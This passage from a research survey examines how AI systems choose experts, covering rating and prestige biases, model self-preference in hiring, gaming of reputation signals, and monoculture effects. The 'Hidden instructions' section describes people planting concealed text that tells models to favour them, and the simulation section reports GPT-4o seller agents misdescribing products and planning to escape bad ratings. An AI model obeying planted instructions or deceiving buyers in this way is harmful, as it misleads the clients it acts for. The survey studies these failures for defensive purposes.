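Search also made the model less likely to recommend advisory firms with disclosed misconduct, such as a criminal conviction or a regulatory sanction. In the registry, 5.1% of firms have disclosed misconduct, compared with 18.3% of the firms the model recommended from memory. Part of the difference arises because the model favoured large firms, which have more disclosures. But even among firms with over 100 employees, 31.5% of its picks had disclosed misconduct, against an average of 22.6%. With search, only 1.7% of all the firms it recommended did. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest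 that a model remembers the firms people have written about most, and that people write about firms involved in scandals. They couldn't inspect the training data to confirm this.

When the model can search the web, the quality of its recommendations seems to depend on which pages it finds. The nursing homes it recommended averaged 4.44 stars in the official ratings, compared with 2.88 for all homes in the same areas, and 36% of the citations in those answers were to government sites. In its answers about doctors, 0.3% of the citations were to government sites. Those answers relied on marketing and appointment-booking pages, and there was no clear sign that the recommended doctors were better than others.

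Restaurants were a useful extra case because Google Maps shows both their customer ratings and their number of reviews. The restaurants that the model recommended with search had 2.9 times as many reviews as the typical restaurant, but their ratings were only 0.11 stars higher. In the physician audit, by contrast, the rating mattered much more than the number of reviews, probably because the prompt already included all the invented doctors. When an agent has to find the candidates itself, it is much more likely to find well-known ones.

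### Trusted sources

A model may also favour a candidate because of the organisation they are associated with. The best evidence comes from tests on news outlets, journals and shops. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of items with essentially the same content but different source names, and asked which was better. Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly favoured some sources, though each source would have won about half the time if only content mattered. Where models had strong preferences, their rankings of the sources were strongly correlated, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same web text. This is some evidence for monoculture, so switching to another company's model may not change which sources win.

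Some of these preferences make sense. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the medical journal NEJM 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. But some models treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent age in years, which doesn't make sense. When Khan and colleagues asked the models directly which sources they preferred, the answers often differed from the ranking implied by their choices.

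In a more realistic test, the models chose between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles about each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-wing and centrist articles. Telling a model what to look for seems to work better than telling it what to ignore. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price among sellers on Amazon, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

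None of these tests involved individual people. A consultant's employer or a scientist's university may affect an AI system's choice the way an outlet's name does, but that is an inference.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with agents that search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The agents ran on twelve mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Every model favoured some websites over others, even when the items met the same requirements and appeared in the same place in the list.

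Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one. When the agent neither clearly favoured nor disfavoured either item's source website, it chose the worse item 19% of the time. That rose to 68% when the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site, and fell to 2% when the sites were the other way round. These figures are medians across models and types of search. The items could have differed in other ways, so the researchers also swapped the source labels while keeping the content fixed. The same content did better under the preferred label in every model and every type of search, by between 2.5 and 64.7 points.

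The remedies they tried had mixed success:

- Hiding web addresses and site names weakened the preferences but didn't remove them.
- Many product listings gave no price, and agents tended to assume that a favourite shop was cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preferred shop's share of choices by 28 points in one model but by only 3 in another, which still chose that shop about 94% of the time.
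- A general instruction that the shop's web address had nothing to do with the price changed the share by about 1 point in either direction.
- Telling the agent that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 points. But this just replaces one prejudice with another, and someone has to know in advance which shop is at a disadvantage.
- Retraining worked best. Three small models that had favoured Amazon over other shops stopped doing so after training on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time.

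The training experiment also suggests where such preferences might come from. When Amazon had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose Amazon about 80% of the time when the products were equally good. They had learned a reasonable generalisation but applied it where it was irrelevant. If a model's training examples mostly show graduates of one university doing better work, it could plausibly learn to favour them over equally good candidates, though Song and colleagues didn't test this.

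### Prestige in simulated peer review

In the closest test involving individual experts, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Prestige over merit*) had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. They replaced the real authors with invented ones affiliated with Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. The text of each paper stayed the same, so the university was no evidence of the paper's quality.

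Papers from the little-known universities scored about 1.0% lower with the model as editor and 0.6% lower with it as reviewer. The reviewer also recommended rejecting them a little more often, but that result was weak once Howell and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons they had made. The evidence was stronger that being at a little-known university hurt women more than men. The gap in rejection rates between women and men was 1.6 points less favourable to women there than at Harvard and Stanford.

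These effects are small, and they come from one old model and ten papers good enough to be published in *PNAS*. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, which seems plausible because a slightly lower score is more likely to change the decision for those papers.

In the physician audit, working for a university hospital made no clear difference, possibly because the profiles listed only an unnamed "major university hospital system". A model may have much stronger associations with the name Harvard. The doctors also had star ratings, which gave the model more specific information.

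### Compared with human choosers

People aren't very good at using quality records either. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* found that bypass patients in Pennsylvania were more likely to go to surgeons with high online ratings. A good report card on a surgeon's death rate made no measurable difference to their choice.

Gillani and Baig compare their results with *How Online Quality Ratings Influence Patients’ Choice of Medical Providers* (Yaraghi, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an experiment in which 1,000 people chose between pairs of doctors with different ratings. Gillani and Baig conclude that the models have similar preferences to people but put even more weight on ratings. The invented doctors in their audit had no death rates or other outcome statistics, so it didn't test whether a model would use those better than the patients in Pennsylvania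 did. The nursing-home results are encouraging on this point, because the model found an official quality record and recommended homes that were well above average.

Human employers discriminate by name. In one experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, distinctively Black names reduced the rate of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points (cited in Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026). Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a similar test on fourteen language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points, much like the human employers. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of these models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or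 gender.

Newer models mostly avoid the usual human bias, though several have a bias of similar size in the other direction. If many employers use the same model, its bias could affect hiring at all of them.

The direction of a bias can also depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, yet recommended paying them less. Keita and colleagues also found a pay gap when they made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Some of the gap was due to wording, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for a third to three fifths of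 the gap.

It is hard to say which model is the fairest. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which models had more of it. The models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, but tended to follow the usual stereotypes in free writing. An employer can't assume that the model with the best score on one test would do well on another.

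Prestige sways human reviewers too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for authors from top institutions. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers for their own ten papers, so they can't say whether the model gave more weight to a Harvard affiliation than people would have.

Whoever runs a model can delete names and universities before it reads anything. This gives it an advantage over human reviewers, who often guess who wrote an anonymous paper, but a model can sometimes identify the writers too. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers, although it had no internet access and the journal had published them after its training ended. Versions of the papers had circulated earlier, and some had been in the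 news. A model may therefore recognise an expert whose work is already well known online, even without a name, while an unknown expert stays anonymous.

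## How experts and impostors game the signals

Gaming means raising a reputation signal without raising the quality it stands for. Suppose a doctor discovers that AI systems recommend doctors rated 4.7 stars far more often than those rated 4.3. The doctor could look after patients better and wait, perhaps for years, for the rating to rise, or could game it by buying five-star reviews the same day. A surgeon who improves a published death rate by turning away the sickest patients is also gaming, even though the figures are accurate. Rating inflation is different because clients push up everyone's scores and no single expert gains.

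Gaming is defined by its effect on the signal, so it doesn't require bad intent. A client whose agent picks the wrong accountant suffers the same harm whether the accountant lied or just wrote in a style the model rates highly. Intent still matters for deciding what to forbid, and the practices below range from honest upkeep to fraud.

### Making true facts easy to read

Suppose an employment lawyer gets excellent results, but her website shows only a photograph and a phone number. She adds her fees, the courts she appears in and her case outcomes, all accurate, and AI systems start to recommend her. The definition, read literally, would count this as gaming because her signal rose while her work stayed the same. That seems wrong, because her signal was too low for her quality and is now about right. Gaming should therefore mean raising a signal above the level that the quality deserves.

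Generative engine optimisation means shaping online content so that AI systems cite or recommend its subject. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* calls it a twist on search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting web pages to the top of Google's results. When someone asks a chatbot with web access for a lawyer, the software typically runs a few searches, retrieves some pages and writes an answer from passages in them. An optimiser therefore needs a page that turns up in those searches and contains a passage that answers the question directly. It also helps if other sites repeat the same facts. Marketing agencies sell this service to law firms and clinics as well as shops. A law firm might publish a page on the time limit for unfair dismissal claims, hoping that a chatbot will cite it and name the firm.

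The defence of this trade is that much of what it publishes is true information that clients need anyway. An AI system can't recommend a lawyer for speaking Portuguese if nobody has written down that she does. The trade may also help newcomers. The marketing agency Fractl put about 1,000 buyers' questions from 15 industries to six AI systems and reported in *What AI actually recommends* that 85% of the recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. Fractl has an interest in telling small firms that they can win.

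The main objection is that rankings are relative. If two lawyers are equally good and only one pays an agency, that one gets more of the clients, and the ranking starts to measure marketing budgets even if every page is true. The other lawyer then has to pay as well to get back to where she was. She will also struggle to tell whether the money was well spent. The AI systems that Fractl tested gave a different answer each time, so finding her name in one answer would be very little evidence that the agency had helped.

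Some optimisation breaks Google's rules even when every sentence on the page is true. Google's search spam policies forbid generating large numbers of pages that add nothing for users, including blocks of text that just list towns the page is trying to rank for, and creating sets of pages aimed at particular cities that all send visitors to one place. A law firm with forty near-identical pages for forty towns, all leading to the same office, could violate these policies.

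### Writing in a style the model favours

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models prefer their own wording when they screen job applicants. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools became common, removed each summary paragraph, and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The same model then compared the two summaries, shown side by side in random order, and picked the stronger one. Both summaries described the same person, so only the writing could differ in quality.

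The models usually chose their own summaries over those written by people. After Xu and colleagues controlled for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is a model's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing the person's. GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the person's about 9 times.

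All three models checked against human judges tended to choose their own summaries even where the judges preferred the person's. The judges compared some of the pairs because statistical controls can't completely rule out that the models just write better summaries. This check was small, with three judges per comparison and 30 pairs for each judge.

The preference was much less consistent when a model compared its own writing with another model's. Both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over GPT-4o's. This suggests that an applicant gains more from using any capable model than from guessing which one the employer has. When a model polished an existing summary, which is how many people use these tools, the preference was generally smaller but still clear for most models.

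Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Each pool held ten résumés from five candidates, who each appeared once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by an AI model. The same model then chose four résumés. Those with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in business fields such as sales and accounting. The gaps in real hiring may well be smaller, because each candidate's two résumés listed the same experience, which made wording more likely to decide the outcome than it would be among ten different people.

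The researchers also tried two simple remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they took a majority vote among the model and two much smaller models with little self-preference.

| Model | Self-preference with no remedy | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
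| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Part of the drop in bias comes from the voting method itself. If the two small models had voted at random, the panel would have had half the large model's bias, because random votes favour no one. A panel like this could look fairer while getting worse at spotting good résumés, and the bias figures can't show whether that happened.

An applicant who has a model rewrite an already clear summary is gaming the signal, probably without knowing it. If everyone did it, nobody would gain, but until then people who write their own résumés are at a disadvantage. The study covers one paragraph of the résumé and models from around 2024, so the effect in current hiring software could be quite different.

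### Unsupported self-praise

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may have been more discerning or only slower to pick up the page.

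A page on which someone claims to be the best is almost worthless as evidence, because the worst person in the field could publish the same page just as easily. Businesses do publish such pages, and AI systems cite them. Germain mentioned a study, which he didn't name, of questions about the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a list in which a company ranked itself first. Gizmodo also reports that AI answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey came straight from press releases promoting the clinics. Germain worried about people who ask AI which lawyer to hire.

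The hot dog ranking probably worked because nobody else had written about the subject. it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* provides similar evidence. It describes a website for an invented deodorant brand, with no fake reviews or paid coverage. Three weeks after the site launched, ChatGPT with web search named the brand first in all four answers to narrow questions about skin irritation from particular ingredients. ChatGPT didn't mention the brand in any of 13 other tests, which included broader questions such as which deodorants were best. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it.

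An established claim is also harder to displace, even if it is false. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that put her first, but the AI system she tested still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other sites had repeated his claim by then, including the BBC in his article explaining that it was untrue.

Questions about experts are often narrow. Few pages compare patent lawyers in a medium-sized town, so a ranking published by one of those lawyers could make up most of what an AI system finds. This is an inference from tests with hot dogs and deodorant. Lawyers also appear in official registers, which an AI system could check.

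The companies changed their answers. When Gizmodo tried the question again, Google's AI replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of well-known reporters and, when pressed, replied that the information about Germain came from a single misleading or humorous source. These changes may have covered only the case that made the news. Germain had also planted a second hoax, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of the Scientific American podcast searched for it during their interview, Google's AI described the invented officers as real.

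On 15 May 2026 Google added attempts to manipulate AI answers to its definition of search spam. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google said it made the change to clarify that the policies cover all of Google Search (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 2026). It also says it was already enforcing these rules (Ticong, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, 2026). If so, its enforcement missed Germain's page in February, and the new wording alone wouldn't have stopped it.

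### Invented credentials and reviews

Self-praise becomes fraud when someone invents facts to win business, such as a degree, an award or a satisfied client. Fractl tested how little an impostor needs by making up a company with no website, customers or history and placing it among five real competitors in simulated search results. ConsumerAffairs reports that six of nine models recommended the fake company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two others did so less often or with caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

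The simulation skipped the step of getting into the search results, which may be the hardest one for an impostor. But it showed that most of these models treated appearing in the results as enough evidence that a business existed. For a doctor or a lawyer, an agent could check the official register, which would catch someone with no licence but not a licensed lawyer who invented an award.

People can also invent things about a rival. Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing software, created a fake brand with an official FAQ page, then planted a false investigation of it on the blogging site Medium. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all repeated the Medium version instead of the official one, according to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*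 reports the objection that the brand had no history or outside mentions, so the models had nothing established to check the article against. That is a good reason not to apply the result to famous brands, but many capable professionals also have little online besides a website, which could make them easy targets.

Ratings are harder to fake than web pages where a platform checks that a job took place, but a fake rating is also worth more. With 16 fake five-star reviews, a doctor with 12 reviews averaging 4.3 could reach 4.7, which was a big advantage in the physician audit. A doctor with 400 reviews and the same average would need 534. Pulling each expert's average towards the group average protects against luck but much less against fraud. If this is done by adding 50 reviews at a group average of 4.3 to each expert's total, an impostor with 52 fake five-star reviews and no real ones would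 rank above an accountant with 400 honest reviews averaging 4.7.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University, tested invented credentials and reviews. Some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want two particular services from a contractor with a background-checked crew. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. In some runs a business added false claims to its description, such as certificates it didn't have, thousands of invented happy customers, or warnings that its competitors were dangerous.

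These claims had little effect on the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by anything the researchers tried, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly as resistant. GPT-4o was more vulnerable. Fake credentials and fake popularity worked particularly well on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, leading them to pay the dishonest businesses more often.

This is good news for shoppers, but it may not apply to hiring experts. In the simulation, a good choice meant a business that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring awards. Someone choosing a surgeon does need to know about qualifications, and an agent would have to tell real ones from fake ones, which the simulation didn't test.

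### Hidden instructions

Some people add text telling the model to prefer them to a web page, profile or CV, often where a human reader won't notice it. This text gives the model no useful information or reason to choose them, but it can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, and it may treat part of the material as an instruction.

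Bansal and colleagues tested a mild and a more forceful version of such instructions. They often made the weaker models send every payment to the cheating business. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the false claims, partly followed the forceful version in the restaurant market. Sonnet 4.5 resisted both versions, so the weakness isn't inevitable, but an expert who tries the trick on many agents needs it to work on only some of them.

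Google bans text that human visitors can't easily see if its only purpose is to manipulate search engines, but allows hidden text that helps people who use screen readers. An employer who reads only the model's shortlist is unlikely to notice either kind of hidden text.

### Answering first

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and in most cases almost never took the third. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Sonnet 4.5, which false claims had hardly affected, took the first offer every time in some tests.

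When AI agents favour fast replies, a business gains more from replying faster than from improving its work. A roofer with an automatic reply system beats one who is up on a roof when the enquiry arrives, even if the other is the better roofer. Replying quickly is honest and clients like it, so it is at most a mild form of gaming. But it leads the agent to hire the roofer who replies first, even though the client wanted the best one.

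The agents seem to have stopped looking once they had an acceptable offer. A business's place in the search results made little difference to the strongest models, so they could apparently compare options that arrived together. If that is right, an agent that waited for a deadline and then compared all the offers might avoid the problem.

Giving agents more options didn't help either. When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the extra names confused some of the models. An impostor might exploit this by filling a directory with so many unconvincing profiles that agents miss the good ones. How practical this is depends on what a new profile costs.

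### Throwaway identities

Platforms rely on bad reviews to punish cheats, who can often escape those reviews by opening a new account. A simple calculation shows when this is profitable.

Suppose a good reputation brings a consultant an extra 10 in income each period. The consultant values income one period away at 0.9 of its face value, income two periods away at 0.81, and so on, so the reputation's future value is 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + ... = 90. Now the consultant gets a chance to make an extra 60 by cheating a client. If cheating would permanently destroy the reputation, the consultant would give up 90 to gain 60, a net loss of 30.

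But suppose a new identity costs 5 and recovers 45, half of the old name's value. The loss is then only 90 − 45 + 5 = 50, so cheating to gain 60 is profitable. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Loss from cheating | Does cheating for 60 pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The name is permanent | 90 | No |
| A new identity costs 5 and recovers half the value | 50 | Yes |
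| A new identity costs 20 and recovers half the value | 65 | No |
| A new identity costs 5 and recovers a quarter of the value | 72.5 | No |
| The name is permanent, but the consultant discounts at 0.8 | 40 | Yes |

The last row describes someone who cares less about the future, perhaps because they plan to leave the business soon. For such a person, even a permanent name may not be enough.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents a much fuller version of this calculation. It is mainly applied to AI agents that sell services, because their operators may be able to abandon one account and open another easily. In the model, a seller attracts business through its average score and the depth of its track record. In each period, the seller can either work honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to put in, or take some of the money clients have entrusted to it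 and continue from a worse position.

In this model, a better reputation can make cheating more tempting. Suppose a financial adviser earns 1 per client each period, so that with a discount factor of 0.9 each client is worth 9 in future income. The adviser could steal 12 per client, but would then lose all that future income and pay 60 to start again. With ten clients, theft would bring in 120 and cost 150. With thirty, it would bring in 360 and cost 330, so an adviser who was honest with ten clients would now have a reason to steal. If the adviser could steal only 8 per client, each new client would make honesty more attractive instead. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which temptation grows with reputation, and the danger is greatest where experts handle large sums for small fees. An AI system that kept sending clients to the top-rated adviser could make theft profitable for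 that adviser.

They also compare a seller who has to start again under a new name after a fraud with one who keeps the old name and takes the bad reviews. For a well-established seller, keeping the old name is the milder punishment, other things being equal, because much of the long record survives. Five one-star reviews would lower a 4.7 average across 400 reviews to only about 4.65. An agent that looked only at the average would hardly notice that the last five clients had lost their money.

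*Tempting the Agent* is theoretical, but a simulation gives some idea of how AI sellers behave. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers earned $4 per item for selling a good product honestly and $6 for passing off a bad one as good. Buyers found out the true quality only after paying and could then leave a rating.

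The researchers questioned the sellers before they acted. In the market with ratings alone, 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when ratings would no longer matter. The questions may have suggested these plans to the sellers, but sellers did cheat in the simulation, misdescribing the product in about 46 of 357 sales.

In another version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. Misdescribed sales fell to 14 out of 462, and both sellers and buyers ended up better off. The deposits did much less to prevent deception during a simulated price war. Each version ran only five times, with a single model from 2024. Gatta and colleagues add that deposits tie up honest sellers' money, which reduces what they gain from staying honest.

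Both papers are about sellers in general, so applying them to human experts takes some care. A medical licence takes years to earn and belongs to one person, so besides showing that a surgeon once passed some exams, it makes it hard for them to escape a bad record by starting again under a new name. A free profile on RentAHuman is easy to replace. Software testers and people who grade AI answers usually don't need a licence, so they could also drop a bad record easily on a site that doesn't check who they are.

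A selector can protect itself by distrusting new identities, as in the table row where a new identity recovers only a quarter of the old value. But this also holds back honest beginners, because they look the same as cheats with a second account.

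## Whether the work concentrates on a few people

An agent that distrusts new accounts sends more work to people with a track record, so a few experts may end up with most of it. This concentration is different from many selectors making the same choice and from every selector rejecting the same qualified person, and any of the three can happen without the others.

Suppose an insurer's agent sends 9,000 of a state's 10,000 scans to the same three radiologists, while the hospitals with the other 1,000 all choose different people. The work is highly concentrated, even though the selectors rarely agree and every radiologist gets some work. Now suppose 100 hospitals rank the same 100 radiologists in the same order and each hires one full-time, so that every radiologist gets exactly one job even though the hospitals agree completely.

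A good candidate can also miss out everywhere when selectors disagree and nobody gets more than one job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that someone can be second on every list and still get nothing. If two hospitals have one post each, one may hire Ana and the other Ben, so Cem, whom both ranked second, gets neither post.

### How early luck persists

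When an agent hires someone, the client often leaves a review. The models in the physician audit favoured doctors with more reviews, so each job can help an expert get the next one.

A simple model shows how far the loop can concentrate work. Two equally good accountants start with one review each. Each new client picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to their numbers of reviews, and then leaves that accountant a review. After 100 clients, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, so there is about an even chance that one accountant has had at least 75 clients. If each client had tossed a coin instead, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be less than one in a million. The lead also tends to last, because each new review changes the proportions less than the one before.

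Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this with real people in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly split the rest into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

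Downloads were more unequal in the worlds with visible counts, and the most popular songs differed from world to world. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one of the eight worlds with counts and 40th in another. The best songs rarely flopped and the worst rarely became hits, but luck accounted for much of how the others did. Both the inequality and the unpredictability grew when the site sorted the songs by downloads, which is closer to how an AI system presents a ranked list.

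A bad accountant who gets lucky early will probably collect some bad reviews, whereas a song's download count doesn't show whether people were glad they downloaded it. The loop should therefore be weakest where clients can judge the work, and strongest where they can't or where nearly everyone gets five stars.

### The cost of trying a newcomer

Newcomers need a track record to get hired, but they can't build one until someone hires them. A selector that avoids them may be making a sensible choice.

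Suppose an established translator does acceptable work 90% of the time. One newcomer in four would manage 98% and the others 80%, but nobody can tell them apart in advance. On average, a newcomer does acceptable work 84.5% of the time, so a client with only one document to translate should choose the established translator.

A client with many documents might give a newcomer ten of them as a trial. With an extra 5.5% chance of failure on each, the client can expect about half a failed document more than usual. If the trial shows how good the newcomer is, there is a one in four chance that the client has found someone 8 points better. That is an average gain of 2 points on each later document, so the client needs about 28 more documents to make up for the extra failures. In practice it takes longer, because ten documents don't reliably show how good a translator is. One who succeeds on 80%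 of documents will get through all ten without a failure about one time in nine.

A platform that places thousands of jobs could easily recover this cost. Most individual clients couldn't, and much of the benefit would go to other people who read their reviews. The company behind an AI assistant could spread the trials across its users, but each user asked for the best translator, not to test one. Trials of surgeons are even harder to justify, because a failed trial harms a patient. Hedden and Raghavan, who mostly defend shared algorithms, accept that these algorithms tend to favour candidates about whom there is less uncertainty.

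The way a platform calculates ratings can help keep work from concentrating on a few people. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance market where newcomers start with a rating based on the community's average. Each new job reduces the weight of the worker's older ones. In one set of runs, that weight shrank by 15% each time, so even the longest record counted for no more than about seven jobs. A newcomer can catch up with that much sooner than with 400 reviews. But a few unlucky jobs can also sharply lower a good veteran's rating. The workers in this simulation were AI agents, so it shows how such rules operate but not how human freelancers would respond to them.

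### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

When several employers compete for the same few experts, using the same AI system to choose them can make all the employers worse off, even if the system chooses more accurately than people do.

Suppose two firms each need an accountant, and three people apply, two good and one bad. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm can rely on its own reviewer, who ranks the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. It can instead buy a more accurate ranking tool, for which those figures are 2%, 32% and 66%. The reviewers' errors are independent, but if both firms buy the tool, they get the same ranking.

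If both firms use the tool, they hire its top two applicants, and one firm gets the bad applicant 34% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the firm that chooses first hires the bad applicant 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the second firm's reviewer independently assesses the two remaining applicants and prefers the bad one 25% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the bad applicant is then 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5%, slightly lower than the 34% with the tool.

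The firms will buy the tool anyway. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the bad applicant.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own reviewer | Other firm uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewer | 16.25% | 17.25% |
| The tool | 9.1% | 17.0% |

Each firm is better off with the tool whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up at 17.0%, when they could have had 16.25%.

These numbers are invented, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that the same thing can happen under two fairly general conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either ranking is still better, on average, than the person in second place on it. The second is that a firm choosing second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. When both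 conditions hold, then however good the human reviewers are, there is some more accurate tool that both firms would rationally adopt and that would lower the average quality of their hires.

The losses in their examples are mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551, on a scale where candidates range from 0 to 1. In another example the loss was about 4%. If the tool is much more accurate than the reviewers, everyone gains from it. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in some cases with 15 candidates a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

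The result also depends on whether both firms can hire the same accountant. If they could, both would get the tool's first choice, who would be the bad applicant only 2% of the time. So if tax advisers or lawyers have plenty of free hours, a shared tool could improve the average choice while concentrating the work on a few people.

### Rejected by everyone

Suppose ten selectors each wrongly reject a qualified person 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten reject that person in about one in ten million cases (0.2^10). If they share all their errors, all ten reject that person in one in five cases.

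Real selectors fall in between, but even a little shared judgment removes most of the protection. Suppose the ten reach a common verdict on only one person in ten, perhaps because they all read the same misleading web page, and judge everyone else independently. They then shut out about one qualified person in fifty.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models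 improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore overlap more.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated a market where each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got none. Using different models greatly reduced the share without interviews, though much less than independent judgement would have. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so 20% is not the share of qualified applicants who got no interview.

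Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced some of this agreement to how companies train their models. A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers. The paper compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models on invented applicants for 76 graduate occupations. In each test, a model chose which of two applicants to interview. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked the other applicant more than half the time.

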